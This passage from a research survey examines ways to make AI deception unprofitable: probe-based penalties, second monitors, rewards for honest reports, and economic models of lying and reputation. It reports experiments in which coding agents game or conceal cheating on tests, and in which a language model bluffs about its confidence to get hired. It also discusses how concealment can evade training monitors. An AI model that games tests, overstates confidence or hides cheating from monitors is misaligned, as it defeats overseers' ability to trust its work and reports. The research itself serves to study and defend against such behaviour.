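Published training runs give some evidence against the idea that heavier penalties mainly produce concealment. Hochberg reanalysed results from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study that trained language models to write code. The models earned a reward for passing a visible test, while further tests stayed hidden. They also received a penalty based on the score of a deception probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity.

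The measure of misbehaviour is the share of solutions that pass the visible test minus the share that pass all tests. A large gap means many solutions only appear to work. The original study treated a gap above 30 percentage points as a sign of a deceptive model.

| Strength of the penalty | Runs with a gap above 30 points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
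| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

Large gaps became much less common as the penalty grew. The hidden tests do not depend on the probe, so a model could not produce this result just by fooling the probe.

The comparison does not test Hochberg's model directly, because the penalty applied throughout training, while the model describes one that begins after the agent has learned to cheat. The runs also do not show what the agent gave up to conceal its cheating or how often the probe would have caught it. The gap can be large because of honest mistakes or small because solutions fail even the visible test. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a general claim that penalties make matters worse, and Hochberg acknowledges that the data do not show penalties increasing concealment.

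The same runs show that a low detector score is poor evidence of good behaviour. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 119 ended with a probe score of 0.1 or less, and 75 of those still had gaps above 10 points. Hochberg then ran the same answers through the original, untrained model and scored them with the same probe. Only 67 runs had low scores on both measures, and 33 of them had gaps above 10 points. All 33 had weak regularization, which agrees with the results of Cundy and Gleave. The penalty is not always the cause of a low score, because the models' internal activity also changed in runs without a penalty.

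### Telling removal from concealment

A fall in detected deception can mean that deception has stopped or that it now goes undetected. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* calls the disappearance of visible bad behaviour ambiguous for this reason. The same ambiguity arises in the economics of crime. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, shows that when offenders can invest in avoiding detection, tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests but more crime.

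Hochberg proposes comparing the training monitor with a second monitor that plays no part in training. If both detect overt cheating equally often and the second detects concealed cheating with a higher probability d′_K, the expected difference between the shares of episodes they flag is

(d′_K − d_K) × (share of episodes with concealed cheating).

In the example, the second monitor detects 60% of concealed cheating and the training monitor detects 10%. Concealed cheating occurs in 30% of episodes, so the second monitor flags 18% of episodes and the training monitor flags 3%. An audit of about 50 episodes would have an 80% chance of revealing this difference. If the second monitor detected only 30% of concealed cheating, the audit would need nearly 200 episodes for the same chance.

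The test fails if the agent's concealment also works against the second monitor, since the two would then agree while the cheating continued. Different false alarm rates could also make them disagree when the agent isn't cheating. The second monitor therefore needs to use a different kind of evidence, and the developer has to measure its error rates separately. Even the original detector can retain some information, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. Many lies from the model with 93% deceptive answers scored just below the flagging threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

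### Removing the reward for deception

One alternative is to make cheating worthless whether or not anyone detects it, for instance by fixing the flaw that lets a shortcut pass as a solution. In Hochberg's model, overt cheating then yields −k and concealed cheating yields −c − k. Concealment only lowers the return by c, so training never favours it.

Cheating can disappear slowly under this approach, because an agent on an unsolvable task loses only k by trying. In the example, overt cheating takes about 90 units of training time to halve relative to giving up, whereas under the penalty, concealed cheating overtakes overt cheating in five units. Developers also tend to fix the flaws that their monitors reveal, so over time they may leave in place the flaws that the monitors do not detect.

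*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested a related approach without any training. The researchers gave AI coding agents tasks in which the tests contradicted the written instructions, and told the agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set. When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary version of the benchmark. Letting the agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance and prevented some of the cheating.

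In the Chilean fish market, the government could lower the gain from illegal sales by informing buyers. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) report that an information campaign had two thirds of the effect of the best monitoring scheme and almost the same cost-effectiveness. The government later expanded the campaign because it was easier to run.

### Paying for honest reports

An agent that cannot solve a task has little to lose by cheating, because honesty earns it nothing. The other alternative in Hochberg's paper keeps the penalty and adds a reward r for reporting that a task cannot be solved. The developer checks a share s of these reports and pays nothing for false ones. If the agent believes that the task is unsolvable with probability w, a report pays

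r × [1 − s × (1 − w)].

On a task that the agent knows to be unsolvable, this is r, which has to exceed the 0.87 that the agent gets from concealed cheating. The reward for admitting failure must therefore be almost as large as the reward for success. *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (Henderson, 2024) reports an online experiment with people in which small rewards for honesty had no effect or backfired. Small chances of large rewards did reduce cheating when combined with punishments.

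A large reward also gives the agent a reason to report tasks that it could solve. With r at 1, a false report on a task known to be solvable yields 1 − s, so the developer has to check more than 5% of reports to make honest work more attractive. But if the developer checks too many, an unsure agent may avoid reporting. At 20%, concealed cheating remains the best action when the agent estimates the chance that a task is unsolvable at between about 8% and 35%. At 14%, concealment is never the best action, but the agent still reports every task that it thinks has more than an 8% chance of being unsolvable. The right share depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer usually does not know.

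Timing may matter as much as the size of the reward. Hochberg simulated a neural network that used the same weights for solvable and unsolvable tasks. When the penalty and the reward for reports began together, 50 of 100 runs still ended with concealed cheating. When the reward began before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports. The concealment probably arises because false reports on solvable tasks earn less reward than honest work, so the network learns to report less often in general. By the time it would benefit from reporting unsolvable tasks, it rarely tries to.

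OpenAI is adopting part of this approach after the July incident. It is expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. When its misalignment monitors flag an episode, it leaves the training reward unchanged because it also sees the risk that a penalty would teach models to conceal their misalignment.

Some models cheat less when they can report a problem instead, even if reporting earns no reward. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, with a relatively small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

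## Other ways of making deception unprofitable

A detection penalty can be no better than its detector. Besides removing the reward for deception or rewarding honest reports, a designer can penalize false statements directly, let deceivers lose their reputation, write rules under which telling the truth earns the most, or show the evaluator more of what the agent did.

### Charging for false statements

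*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a sender who loses utility with every false claim, whether or not the listener believes it. The loss can come from audits, the work of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. If audits catch a fixed share of false claims, a risk-neutral sender treats the risk of a penalty as a certain loss equal to the expected penalty.

In Kartik's main example, the sender knows a value t between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to act as if it were higher by an amount b. Claiming the value m costs k × (m − t)². The listener knows b and k but not t. Senders with low values each make a different claim, which exceeds the truth by

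(b/k) × (1 − e^(−km/b)).

The listener can undo this exaggeration and recover t exactly. No claim can exceed 1, so senders with high values all claim 1, and the listener learns only that their values are high.

The table uses b = 0.25, a conflict of interest large enough that the listener would learn nothing if lying carried no penalty. The uncertainty left is the listener's average squared error as a share of what it would be if the listener had no information.

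| Cost of lying, k | Senders who reveal their value | Claim if the true value is 0.20 | What that claim costs | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28% | 0.71 | 0.064 | 38% |
| 1 | 66% | 0.40 | 0.040 | 4% |
| 4 | 90% | 0.26 | 0.015 | 0.1% |

A higher k helps the listener. In this example it also lowers the total cost to the sender with a value of 0.20, because that cost depends on the square of the exaggeration, and the square shrinks faster than k grows. But almost every sender exaggerates at every level of k. With k = 1, a sender who truthfully claimed 0.20 would lead the listener to infer a value of about 0.06, since the listener expects exaggeration. Honest agents therefore have to either bear the cost of exaggerating or let the listener underrate them, even if nobody accuses them of anything.

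Kartik shows that the same behaviour remains an equilibrium even when the sender can withhold information without a direct penalty, as long as the listener assumes the worst about any sender who does.

### Charging for misleading statements

The designer could instead penalize the agent for the false beliefs its statements cause. A predictable exaggeration then incurs no penalty if the listener corrects for it. Eilat and Neeman (2023) similarly point out that a receiver who does not believe the sender cannot be deceived.

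Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, put both charges into one model. Their sender has to use an imperfect language. A job candidate's grades and past titles, for example, may overstate or understate the candidate's real ability. A résumé that lists them accurately is literally true but passes the error on to the employer. The sender gains as the listener's estimate of the state rises, and pays

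(c/2) × (distance from the literally true report)² + (e/2) × (error caused in the listener's belief)².

The next table applies their formulas to a candidate who knows their own ability exactly, when ability and the error in the credentials each have a variance of 1.

| Charge for falsehood, c | Charge for misleading, e | Uncertainty left | Average exaggeration | Expected cost to sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
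| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 44% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 0.81 | 0.71 |

If there is no penalty for misleading, raising the penalty for falsehood makes the résumé less exaggerated but no more informative, because the employer already discounts the exaggeration. When both penalties apply, raising the penalty for falsehood makes the résumé less informative, because it pushes the candidate back towards the literal credentials, including their errors. Raising the penalty for misleading leads the candidate to correct those errors, so the employer learns more even though the average exaggeration grows.

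Kartik's result looks like the opposite because the two models have different obstacles to communication. In Kartik's model, words can express the truth exactly but claims have a ceiling, so a penalty for falsehood helps by leaving fewer senders at the ceiling. Bertomeu and Cheynel's model has no ceiling, and the obstacle is the wording itself. They also find that a penalty can help the listener in their setting if the listener does not know how much the sender gains from being believed.

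A higher penalty for misleading always leaves the sender worse off. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that the least costly way to reveal nearly everything is to combine a very high penalty for misleading with a moderate penalty for falsehood, c. In the example, c should be 1, and the sender's expected cost approaches 1. Letting c fall towards zero would also reveal everything, but the sender would exaggerate more and more, at a cost that grows without limit, and would leave if possible. Adding a penalty that rises when a statement is both false and misleading, and is more lenient towards harmless falsehoods, can bring the sender's expected cost close to zero.

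A designer can penalise falsehood by comparing a statement with the facts, but penalising a sender for misleading a listener requires establishing what the sender believed and what the listener concluded. US securities law reflects this difference. The regulator can penalise a material misstatement without showing that investors relied on it, while damages at trial usually require proof that the statement caused a loss.

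### Trust that a deceiver builds before using it

Reputation can make deception unprofitable without fines or courts, provided the counterpart remembers past behaviour. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a partner with unknown motives. The partner becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This can support long relationships without a binding contract, but the partner may eventually benefit from exploiting the trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual pattern in such models as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

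A calculation from Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows what there is to cash in. An adviser sees a sign of whether a risky investment is good, and the sign is right with probability γ. An honest adviser reports it. A biased one wants to sell the investment and always recommends it. If R is the probability that the adviser is honest, and good and bad investments are equally common, a recommendation raises the client's estimate that the investment is good from 0.50 to

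(1 − R + R × γ) / (2 − R).

When γ is 0.9, this is 0.63 for an adviser with a reputation of 0.5 and 0.83 for one with a reputation of 0.9. The better reputation makes a false recommendation about two and a half times as influential. Early honesty therefore raises the payoff of the eventual deception, whereas in the earlier stopping problems it only protected future income.

Morris's main result is that an honest adviser who wants the client to listen next time has a reason to advise against a good investment. Biased advisers recommend the investment more often, so anyone who recommends it loses reputation, even if it turns out well. If the future matters enough to the honest adviser, advice in the current round carries no information. Reputation still restrains biased advisers in the model and helps the client tell the two kinds apart. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost information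 depends on the model's parameters.

### An agent that overstates its confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies reputation in a model of an AI agent that wants to be hired. In each of two rounds, a user has a task and can either do it themselves, which always succeeds, or pay the agent a fee to try. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, then reports high or low confidence. It keeps the fee even if it fails. The user does not know how honest or able the agent is, and sees its result only after hiring it.

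Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task personally costs 6 in effort, and the agent's fee is 2. The user should hire the agent when its chance of success is above 1 − (6 − 2)/10, or 60%. An honest agent would report high confidence only on tasks with a chance of success above 60%.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium. If the user trusted every report, a failure after a confident one would look like bad luck, so bluffing on a hard task would cost the agent nothing. How much the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. For a user who hires only after a confident report, they find three cases:

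- With a strong reputation, the agent survives one failure, so it bluffs on every hard task.
- With a fragile reputation, a failure costs the agent its next fee. If the current fee has weight δ, the next has weight 1 − δ, and a hard task succeeds with probability s, the agent bluffs every time when δ > (1 − δ) × (1 − s). Below that point, it bluffs some of the time.
- With a weaker reputation still, hiring the agent on a confident report leads the user to distrust it afterwards whatever the result. The agent then bluffs every time if it values the current fee above the next one.

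Patience therefore reduces bluffing only for agents whose reputation is at risk. Even when patient, these agents bluff more often the more the user trusts them, because the user blames more of their failures on luck. They may also hide their confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest.

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that it could not overstate its confidence by mistake. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, the model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. In 36 of those combinations, no report could affect its payoff, so the 56% figure also covers cases where bluffing could not have been profitable.

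Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on about 72% of them. When its own payoff estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. But on average it estimated only a 68% chance that a confident report would get it hired, when the user was certain to hire it, and it expected less than half of a later fee that was guaranteed. Like the agents that guessed at their risk of detection, it acted on an overly pessimistic belief, which in this case made it more honest.

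The incentives also distorted answers to real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.82 and its accuracy was 0.73. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.10 to 0.19. When the model reported confidence of at least 0.90, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

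Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with the bluffing seen in the main experiment, a user who takes reports at face value would lose 68% of what an honest agent would have added. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffs could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones. These figures average over an artificial grid of beliefs and come from one model, so they are better evidence of the kind of loss than of its size.

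### Rules that make the truth the best report

In some games the designer can choose payments so that no false report does better than a true one, so nobody has to look for deception. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 70 to one bidder. The table shows what the bidder gains from each of three bids.

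| Highest rival bid | Bids 55 | Bids 70, the truth | Bids 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | wins, gains 20 | wins, gains 20 | wins, gains 20 |
| 60 | loses, gains 0 | wins, gains 10 | wins, gains 10 |
| 80 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 | wins, loses 10 |

The truthful bid is at least as good as the others in every row. The bidder's own bid decides only whether they win, while a rival's bid sets the price. Bidding below their value risks losing a painting they could have bought for less than it is worth to them, and bidding above it risks paying more than it is worth to them. If winners paid their own bids, a truthful bidder would gain nothing, so everyone would bid below their value.

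The designer does not need to know any bidder's value or beliefs, and honest bidders pay no penalty. But the rule protects only against a single bidder misstating a value. If the rival who would have bid 60 agrees to stay out and the next bid is 40, the winner saves 20. A dishonest auctioneer can also invent a bid of 69 and take nearly all of the winner's gain.

The rule works because a bid commits the bidder to buy. A claim such as "this product is high quality" commits the seller to nothing unless someone checks the product later, so an auction cannot ensure that the claim is truthful. The payments must also achieve what the designer wants. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) considers the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to other decisions. This mechanism maximises the total value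 to the participants, so it does not suit a regulator who aims to cut emissions.

A similar tool for forecasts is the proper scoring rule, which rewards accuracy so that forecasters score best on average by reporting their honest probability. Suppose an agent has a 0.30 chance of succeeding at a task and earns 1 minus the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Reporting 0.30 earns 0.79 on average, and reporting 0.60 earns 0.70. If the agent would be hired only by reporting 0.60, it gains by exaggerating whenever the fee is above 0.09. Arghal and colleagues cite several results of this kind, in which scoring rules fail to make forecasters truthful because the forecaster has a stake in the decision or because the decision affects which outcomes anyone sees.

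### When pretending is costly in itself

A false claim can also be unprofitable because the agent has to act as if it were true. Araldo and colleagues study a regulator that pays people to choose a greener option, such as cycling, and pays more to those who need more persuasion. Someone who likes cycling could pretend to be a reluctant cyclist to get the higher subsidy.

In the model, the regulator infers each person's type from past choices, so a keen cyclist who pretends to be reluctant has to drive on days when they would rather cycle. Suppose a keen cyclist values a cycling trip at £2 more than a drive and cycles 80% of the time without any subsidy, while a reluctant cyclist receives a subsidy of £0.90 per cycling trip and cycles 30% of the time. To pass as reluctant, the keen cyclist has to cut cycling from 80% to 30% of trips. They collect an average of £0.27 per trip in subsidies but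 lose £1 per trip by cycling less. If the regulator accepted people's claims about their type, the pretender could keep cycling 80% of the time and collect an average of £0.72 per trip.

Pretending also takes time to work. Let R be the most that the higher subsidy could add to the pretender's expected payoff per round, and let D measure how much a single choice can reveal about which type a person is imitating (the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two types' choices at any subsidy on offer). Araldo and colleagues prove that the gain from pretending in round t is at most

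R × √[D × (t − 1) / 2].

Pretending cannot be profitable in any round where this amount is below the lowest possible cost of imitation. If that cost is 30% of R and D is 0.02, the guarantee covers the first nine rounds. If the types are harder to tell apart and D is 0.01, it covers the first 18. A regulator that learns slowly is harder to manipulate because the pretender needs longer to convince it. However, slow learning also harms honest people, because the regulator takes longer to recognise what subsidy they need.

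In simulations based on travel choices in London, with subsidies of up to £0.90, pretenders lost more than they gained when the regulator learned from behaviour. They gained more than they lost when the regulator immediately believed the types people declared. The model assumes that a pretender imitates one type in every round, so it leaves out a more careful deceiver who acts reluctant just long enough to get the subsidy and then goes back to cycling.

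### Showing the evaluator more

Deception often raises an agent's score because the evaluator sees only a final answer. Li and colleagues start from an earlier result on how far the evaluator must err for this to happen. For example, a policy worth 40 can score at least as well as an honest policy worth 60 only if the evaluator overrates the first by at least 20 more than the second. To counter this, Li and colleagues add a monitor that reads the full record of the agent's actions and a verifier that checks the monitor's accusations before any penalty applies.

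The monitor has to quote the suspect behaviour, quote the evidence and explain how one supports the other. The verifier first checks by simple text matching that both quotations appear in the record, then judges whether the explanation follows. In training, the agent's penalty cannot fall below zero, so a missed deception does not raise the agent's reward, whereas in the formal game it does.

Li and colleagues tested three small open models on three tasks. In role-play, the agent has a hidden motive or has made a mistake, and a user asks about it. In a question-answering task, it can use a forbidden tool that reveals the correct answers. In a shopping task, it can use restricted shortcuts. "Before" refers to models already trained for task success with ordinary reinforcement learning.

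| Measure | Gemma 3 4B, before and after | Qwen3 4B, before and after | Qwen3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive role-play answers | 93% → 6% | 77% → 9% | 31% → 7% |
| Questions where it used the forbidden tool | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Questions answered correctly without the tool | 0% → 38% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 47% |
| Shopping tasks completed without shortcuts | 0% → 67% | 2% → 80% | 0% → 86% |

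The rise in task success partly reflects the starting point, because an agent that always uses the forbidden tool scores zero by definition. But the method also improved on the three models' scores before any of this training, when they answered 16%, 28% and 33% of questions correctly without the tool. The role-play results are less certain, with error margins of 17 to 19 percentage points after training, and another language model judged them.

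Continuing to train the monitor mattered more for role-play than for shopping. When Li and colleagues froze the monitor, Qwen3 8B still deceived in 97% of role-play answers. On the shopping task, the model reached 81% with the frozen monitor, close to the 86% it reached with the full method. A monitor with 3 billion parameters supervised the 8-billion-parameter agent about as well as a larger monitor did.

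The verifier mattered even more, because without the text matching it accepted about half of all flawed accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool on nearly every question. Li and colleagues prove that the agent stays honest if the verifier's errors are less than half the reward for a correct accusation and the penalty still outweighs the gain from deceiving. All of this depends on a complete record. An agent can still profit from a deception that the record doesn't reveal, such as a false account of its reasons that is consistent with everything it did.

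### The five designs with the same payoffs

The final table uses the standard payoffs (100, −100 and 10) except where a design changes them. In this table, exclusion and the wider view cancel the gain from a detected deception but add no fine. Exclusion also takes away the agent's future honest income, worth 200. The last column assumes that the designer wrongly flags 1% of honest acts in every design that requires detection.

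The designs can also support each other. For example, deducting 45 from the agent's payoff for each false statement, detected or not, halves the break-even detection probability from 0.45 to 0.225.

| Design | Deception stops paying when | The designer must know | An agent can still gain from | Honest agents lose per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection penalty | detection is above 0.45 | the detector's error rates | deceptions the detector misses | 1 |
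| Direct cost on false statements | the cost is above 90 | whether each statement is true | true but misleading statements | nothing, if listeners take statements literally |
| Reputation and exclusion | detection is above 0.30, or above 0.90 in the last round | who deceived in the past | the last rounds, or a new name | 2 |
| Rules that favour the truth, or costly imitation | a false claim commits the agent to terms that cost it more than 90 | how the terms affect honest and dishonest agents | collusion, or claims that commit it to nothing | nothing, if the terms cost honest agents nothing |
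| Wider view for the evaluator | the evaluator exposes more than 90% of deceptions | the full record of what the agent did | deceptions that leave no trace in the record | 0.1 |
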